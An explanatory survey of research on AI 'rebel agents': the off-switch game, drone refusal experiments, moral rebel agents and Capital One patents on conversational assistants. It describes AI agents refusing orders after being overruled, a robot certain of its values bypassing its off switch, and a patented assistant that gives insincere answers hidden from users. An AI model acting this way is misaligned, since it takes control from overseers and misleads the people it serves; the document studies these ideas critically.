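Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. A perfectly rational human allows only good actions, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 10p, so it is better than acting at once only if p is below 0.4. If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p), and even a small chance of human error gives the robot a reason to bypass the human.

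In this model, a robot accepts correction because it is uncertain about what the human wants and expects the human to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the exception of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also found that a robot that is too unsure of people's preferences is of little use to them. In their model, the robot learns about those preferences only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

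A rebel agent with a fixed motive is like the robot that is certain. If an order conflicts with its motive, the agent has no reason to treat the order as evidence that the motive is wrong.

### Which refusals each position allows

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is stricter. Microsoft released it on 14 September 2026 for its in-house models (Gibson 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell 2026) describes a 37-page document that will guide development from 2027. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

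The table applies the three positions to four kinds of behaviour. The entries are inferences from the definitions and rules above.

| Behaviour | Aha and Coman | Off-switch game | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, but let the human decide | Allowed | Best if the human usually chooses well | Compatible with the rules |
| Abandon a task without asking | Allowed | Only if the agent expects harm and doubts the human's judgement | Required if finishing would mean working around the rules |
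| Carry out a different plan against orders | Not excluded | Only if the agent expects a benefit and doubts the human's judgement | Not allowed |
| Resist shutdown | Not discussed | Same condition as above | Not allowed |

All three positions allow an AI engineer to report the flaw. In the off-switch game, it would then normally let the supervisor decide. Under Microsoft's draft, it could stop work if continuing would break a rule, but it could not block the release or prevent anyone from shutting it down. The disagreement is therefore more about what an AI agent may do if people overrule it than about whether it may say no.

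### A test with drones and herbicide

*The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer et al., 2018), by Aha and three colleagues, tests rebellion in a simulation with five drones and one operator on a 10-by-10 grid containing invasive and endangered plants. The operator orders the drones to spray the invasive plants, but the herbicide kills every plant within one square. When a drone sees an endangered plant in range, it objects, explains why and suggests other goals if it can. If the operator overrules the objection, the drone either gives in or refuses for good.

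Boggs and colleagues randomised whether the operator overruled an objection and whether the drone gave in, setting the probability of each to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They also used three densities of plants and three ratios of endangered to invasive ones, and ran each combination three times.

More refusals saved more endangered plants but also left more invasive ones alive. Varying the operator's firmness across its full range changed both the survival of endangered plants and the removal of invasive ones by about 60 percentage points, while varying the drones' willingness to give in changed them by about 20. Boggs and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a drone's persistence matters only after the operator has overruled it. But the operator's firmness also matters only if the drone gives in. In a single exchange, the probability that the drone sprays is the chance that the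 operator insists multiplied by the chance that the drone gives in, so the two should matter equally. Something else in the simulation must have contributed, perhaps the operator giving refused targets to other drones.

Persistent refusal raised the overall score when endangered plants counted double, lowered it when removing invasive plants counted double, and made no difference when the two counted equally. This result follows almost directly from the design. It doesn't show that drones can judge when to refuse, because a drone that decides at random is as likely to give in when its spray would kill five endangered plants as when it would kill one.

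### Disobedience with a shared mission

Reuth Mirsky's work on "intelligent disobedience" is modeled on guide dogs, which refuse to lead their handlers into traffic. Mirsky cites Coman and Aha for cases in which a machine seems to rebel but has only misunderstood an instruction. Her account is narrower than theirs because it covers only agents that share a lasting mission with their human teammates, such as keeping a blind person safe.

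She uses a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. The agent keeps track of its standing objectives, interprets the immediate command, infers the person's plan, checks the plan against both sets of objectives, and mediates if it finds a conflict. Inferring the plan lets the agent object early. For example, if the next turn is safe but the route leads to a dangerous crossing, a guide robot can propose another route before making the turn. R-HTN would miss this danger because it checks only one action ahead.

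Mirsky also describes six levels of autonomy, from a factory arm that repeats fixed motions (level 0) to a system that runs a farm without human oversight (level 5). At level 2, a robot vacuum refuses to continue when a small animal is in its way. At level 5, disobedience means rejecting the whole mission, which contradicts the assumption that the agent remains committed to it. Mirsky wants human designers to keep "ultimate control" and warns that attackers could turn an agent's ability to disobey against its own safeguards. Her paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment.

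Mirsky directs researchers to the Rebellion and Disobedience in AI workshop, or RaD-AI, which lists *AI Rebel Agents* among its key publications. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) cites Coman and Aha in proposing a system that rebels against itself, in which one layer ranks possible answers and another vetoes those that violate norms of fairness.

### When a user may overrule a refusal

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues adopt Coman and Aha's four stages but consider only refusals of explicit commands. They drop the requirement that the command conflict with the agent's own motivation. A robot may refuse because its battery is empty or because another robot is responsible for the job. It must always give reasons, and in some cases the user can overrule it by showing authority and accepting liability.

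In their scheme, a user cannot overrule a refusal when the task is impossible or would endanger others. The user can overrule a refusal that protects only the user and, in an emergency, one that protects the machine or its efficiency. The AI engineer could keep refusing because the flaw threatens people who have not accepted the risk.

The scheme's weak point is that users can also overrule refusals made on ethical or legal grounds. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. Under the scheme, its user could accept liability and make it send them, although the recipients have no more say than bystanders near a dangerous machine. Slavkovik and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they have not tested whether the categories work in practice.

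### Moral rebels

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) replaces the rebel agent's personal motives with explicit moral rules. An agent has to rescue one assigned victim and may come across others on the way. The paper renames Coman and Aha's compliant agent "amoral" to stress that it does no moral reasoning. A utilitarian agent makes detours that increase a utility score, while a deontic agent avoids hazard zones. A fourth agent combines these two rules, and a "dutiful" agent also rejects any detour that would make the assigned rescue impossible.

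Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five on 1,000 random maps of 20 by 20 cells, each with five victims and five hazard zones. Every victim had a deadline of 45 time units. The table gives the results when crossing a hazard broke a rule but took no extra time.

| Agent | Makes detours for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victims rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
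| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also rescued more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic one, averaging 1.54 against 1.36. When each step into a hazard took six time units instead of one, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6 per cent, below the dutiful agent's 81.2 per cent.

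The utilitarian agent's poor results are not strong evidence against utilitarian reasoning, because the agent looks ahead only to the moment when it picks up the extra victim. Its score adds 50 points for each victim on board and subtracts 100 for each death, but it leaves out the assigned victim's death if the detour causes that death later. The dutiful agent's additional check partly makes up for this omission.

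Rebellion based on the deontic rule, which forbids entering hazards, is harder to judge. When crossing hazards took no extra time, it had no effect on anyone in the simulation, and the amoral agent saved every assigned victim, while the dutiful agent broke no rules but failed to save 19 per cent of them. Whether its rebellion was moral depends on whether the rule justified losing those lives, a question the agent has no means of raising.

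## Conversational AI patents at Capital One

By 2019, Coman had moved from the Naval Research Laboratory to Capital One. *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (Bach and Marling, 2019) lists her under her Capital One affiliation on the programme committee of that year's International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning, and the 2020 volume (Watson and Weber, 2020) gives the same affiliation. Muñoz-Avila also sat on the 2019 committee, and Aha was on the conference's advisory council. Coman had published early work on rebel agents at the conference's workshops and helped organise them in 2016, while at Ohio Northern University.

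Committee lists do not include biographies, so it is an inference that the rebel agents researcher and the Capital One inventor are the same person. The inference is strong, because the field is small and a second Alexandra Coman working in it at the same bank is very unlikely. Neither the lists nor the patents give her job title or show where she works in 2026. The latest patent dates from February 2025, but she may have left the bank before then, since a patent often takes years to go from application to grant.

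### Eleven patents and their inventors

The eleven patents date from February 2020 to February 2025 and have nine distinct titles, two of which appear twice. According to Patent Leaderboard, Erik T. Mueller is a co-inventor on eight of the patents and Rui Zhang on five. Mueller worked with Coman from the start, while Zhang appears only on patents from July 2024 onwards.

AI Council's *Technical Talks* describes Margaret Mayer, a co-inventor on three of the 2020 patents, as a manager of software engineering for messaging and conversational AI at Capital One. Zachary Kulis, a co-inventor on the most recent patent, was a director of software engineering for conversational AI. The two gave a talk about the language technology behind Eno, the bank's customer assistant.

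Some of the inventors therefore worked on a real product, but this doesn't show that Eno uses any of the patented methods. Companies patent many ideas they never use. Patent examiners decide whether a method is new and adequately described, but they don't run it or measure how well it performs.

### Customer stories and thoughtful gestures

*Systems and methods for understanding and solving customer problems* (Coman, Mueller and Mayer, 2020), the first of the patents to be granted, was filed on 5 April 2019. It describes a program that treats a customer's message as a short story with a goal. The program checks whether the story contains enough information to match it to a known problem. If it does, the program selects the response for that problem, adapts it to the customer and carries it out. Suppose a customer writes that she moved house last month and her new card never came. Her goal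 is to have a working card, the problem is probably an old address, and the response is to send a replacement to her new address.

The same three inventors received a patent in June 2020 for a method of generating thoughtful gestures. This application may be older than the one on customer stories, because they had already written about the subject in 2018. Capital One's *Gesture generation challenge for virtual assistants* cites that work and turns the idea into a test for other developers. After a brief conversation with a person, an assistant must describe a suitable gesture that is directed at that person and intended to have a positive effect. The conversation may not be about gestures. If a customer mentions in passing that her daughter has just graduated, the assistant might suggest a card.

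The assistant may also decide that the conversation gave it no basis for a gesture. This is probably the harder part of the test, because a gift based on a misunderstood remark could be worse than no gift. Making that judgment takes some of the social awareness that Coman and Aha wanted in a rebel agent, but the assistant uses it to please someone, not to decide when to object.

### Finding and explaining a discrepancy

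In October 2019, Capital One applied to patent a method of handling complaints. In *Systems and Methods for Automated Discrepancy Determination, Explanation, and Resolution*, Coman and Mueller (2021) start from the observation that customers who ask for an explanation often expected something else. For example, a customer might ask: "Why was I charged $5 for shipping? I thought shipping would be free!" Here the perceived state is the $5 charge the customer reports, the expected state is free shipping, and the discrepancy is the difference between them.

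Customers do not always state both. "I was charged for shipping!!!" implies that the customer expected free shipping, though it is not a question. Other customers include an argument, as in "Why was I charged for shipping? I spent more than $100!" Coman and Mueller read this as asking why there was a charge, *given that* the customer spent more than $100.

The program handles such a message in five steps:

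1. It extracts the perceived state, the expected state and any other assertions, here that the customer spent more than $100.
2. It looks up the customer's order and the company's rules, such as shipping prices, the dates of special offers and the conditions for discounts.
3. It checks the discrepancy, the assertions and the customer's reasoning against that information. If it lacks something, it can ask the customer.
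4. It composes a reply, which can list the relevant facts, confirm or correct what the customer wrote, and explain the charge.
5. If the evidence supports the customer, it can order a remedy such as a refund.

In an invented reply to the customer who said they had spent more than $100, the assistant confirms the $5 charge and explains that a $10 voucher reduced the order from $104 to $94. Free shipping depends on the amount after vouchers. Without the voucher, the same check would have shown that the customer was right, and the assistant would have refunded the $5.

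Checking the reasoning separately from the facts is the most useful part of the method. A customer can be wrong about the charge or the amount spent, or can have both right but draw the wrong conclusion from them, perhaps because the free-shipping offer ended a week earlier. Each mistake needs a different explanation, but a program that recognised only the topic "shipping charge" would have to give all three customers the same general answer.

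However, the method treats the company's rules as the standard. If the company advertised free shipping but forgot to update the rule, the assistant would politely correct a customer who was right. Coman and Mueller let the program pass a message to another system when it fails to produce a reply, but in this case it would produce one. They also propose monitoring the process and refining the rules, which might eventually expose the error.

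The patents suggest interpreting messages with neural networks of a kind common in 2019, trained on labelled examples from customers. A current language model could presumably interpret the messages better, but it would still need the order records and the shipping rules, because skill with language doesn't reveal what a particular customer paid.

### Three meanings of "discrepancy"

The word "discrepancy" also appears in Coman's earlier research, where it has a different meaning.

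| Setting | What conflicts | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-driven autonomy | The state the agent expected and the state it observes | Explains the difference and may form a new goal |
| Rebel agents | The agent's motivation and its assigned goal or course of action | May object, refuse or change the goal |
| Capital One patent | The state the customer expected and the state the customer reports | Checks both, explains the difference and may order a remedy |

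The patent is closer to goal-driven autonomy than to rebel agents. In both the patent and goal-driven autonomy, a program finds a gap between expectation and observation, explains it and then acts. The main difference is that in the patent the expectation is a customer's. The method also resembles case-based reasoning, because one version looks up the discrepancy in a list of common ones, retrieves the stored explanation and adapts it. However, Coman and Mueller justify the method by the needs of customer service, not by Coman's earlier research.

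A motivation discrepancy requires an agent with its own motive, which the assistant doesn't need. The assistant is following the company's rules when it disputes a customer's claim and declines to give a refund, though this may well look like a refusal to the customer. In Coman and Aha's terms, it is a compliant agent, and the refusal is the company's. A rebel agent in the same job might object to a shipping rule it found unfair, or refuse to enforce it.

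### An agent that can be insincere

*Sincerity-aware artificial intelligence-based conversational agents*, a patent by Coman and Mueller, covers an agent that can give an insincere answer and later reveal that it did so. The title refers to the agent's own sincerity rather than the customer's.

The definition of insincerity depends on the agent's conclusions, which are statements it has marked as true, false or, in some versions, unknown. An answer is insincere if it gives the opposite of a conclusion or leaves one out, unless the omitted conclusion was marked as unknown. Sincerity in this sense is different from accuracy. An agent that wrongly concludes that a text is full of errors is sincere if it reports this and insincere if it praises the text instead, even though the praise is correct.

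*Sincerity-Aware Artificial Intelligence-Based Conversational Agents* (2023), the published application, uses the example of a writer who submits a manuscript. The agent has two goals, to encourage the writer to continue and to give useful feedback, and encouragement can have the higher priority. The agent concludes that the grammar is correct, the dialogue is good and the characters are poorly developed. It may also conclude that the writer feels discouraged.

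For each conclusion, the agent calculates how well mentioning it would serve the agent's goals, and how well mentioning a false, reversed version would. The agent can then compare each of these values, called utilities, with a threshold to decide what to include. In the application's example, mentioning the correct grammar might have a utility of 0.9 out of 1.

To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and mentioning the poor characters scores 0.2. If the false statement that the characters are well developed scores 0.3, the agent doesn't mention the characters. If it scores 0.7, the agent tells the writer the false statement. Both answers are insincere by the definition, although most people would probably consider the second worse.

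In either case, the agent stores the writer's text, all the conclusions it reached, which of them it used, and the goals and values that justify each decision. A user with permission can later turn on "sincerity mode" and ask for this record. The writer who received only praise would then learn that the agent had found the characters weak but had put encouragement first. If the user turns the mode on before submitting a text, the agent includes every conclusion in its answer without reversing any.

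The definition of insincerity is too broad. If every omitted conclusion counts, an agent that notices forty things about a manuscript and mentions the five most important is insincere, although it has misled nobody. The definition is also too narrow, because it doesn't cover tone. An agent that describes serious faults in the characters as "a few small things to polish" has mentioned its conclusion without reversing it, but the writer will get the wrong idea.

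### Who may see the truth

According to the application, revealing the justifications may resolve the ethical issues raised by such an agent. That is optimistic, because the writer has to suspect that something is missing before asking, and may have already sent the manuscript to publishers by then.

The writer also needs permission to see the agent's justifications. One of the patent's claims covers an agent that refuses to send them to an unauthorised user, and the program may report a user who asks without permission. Another covers sending them to a second device, which could belong to a supervisor or an auditor. The company could therefore know that the agent had misled a customer without the customer being able to find out. This may do little harm when the agent is a writing tutor, but a bank customer who received a falsely reassuring answer about a fee would have a much stronger case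 for seeing the record.

This refusal to share the record is the only refusal in the application's claims, and it is a form of access control. The agent checks a permission that someone else has set, without considering any motive of its own. Being able to mislead a user does not make an agent a rebel either. The agent in the example is not fully truthful, but it is pursuing the goals it was given.

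The closest idea in Coman's earlier work is counternarrative intelligence, Coman and Aha's term for a rebel agent's skill at justifying itself, honestly or not. Both ideas involve a program whose stated reasons can differ from its actual ones. The resemblance is strong, but the application's description of the method does not mention rebellion.

The stored record could nevertheless help people detect deceptive refusals, as when the delivery robot blames a low battery to avoid an errand. If the robot stored its conclusions and justifications as this agent does, an authorised operator could discover that the battery was full and that the robot objected to the errand itself. This would work only if the robot's decisions came from the stored values. In the patented design they do, because the agent uses those values to choose what to include. When a language model writes its answer directly and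 explains itself afterwards, the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

### Self-disclosure

Coman and Zhang are the only inventors on the patent *Self-disclosing artificial intelligence-based conversational agents*, granted in August 2024. The listing does not include the patent's definition of self-disclosure or the steps of its method. Self-disclosure ordinarily means telling someone personal information about oneself.

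Research on chatbots often considers disclosure by the human. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), for example, discusses how to design conversational interfaces that people can tell about themselves, and notes that people may hold back if they expect the listener to judge or stereotype them. The title of Coman and Zhang's patent instead suggests an agent that discloses something about itself.

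Such an agent could truthfully disclose only a limited amount about itself. Suppose a customer admits to having missed three card payments and feeling embarrassed. The title would fit either of two replies. The assistant might say that it is an automated program and can see the payment dates but not the reasons for them, a useful disclosure because it tells the customer what the assistant knows. It might instead say that it also used to struggle with money. The customer might find this more comforting and reveal more in return, but it would be false, because the assistant has no such past.
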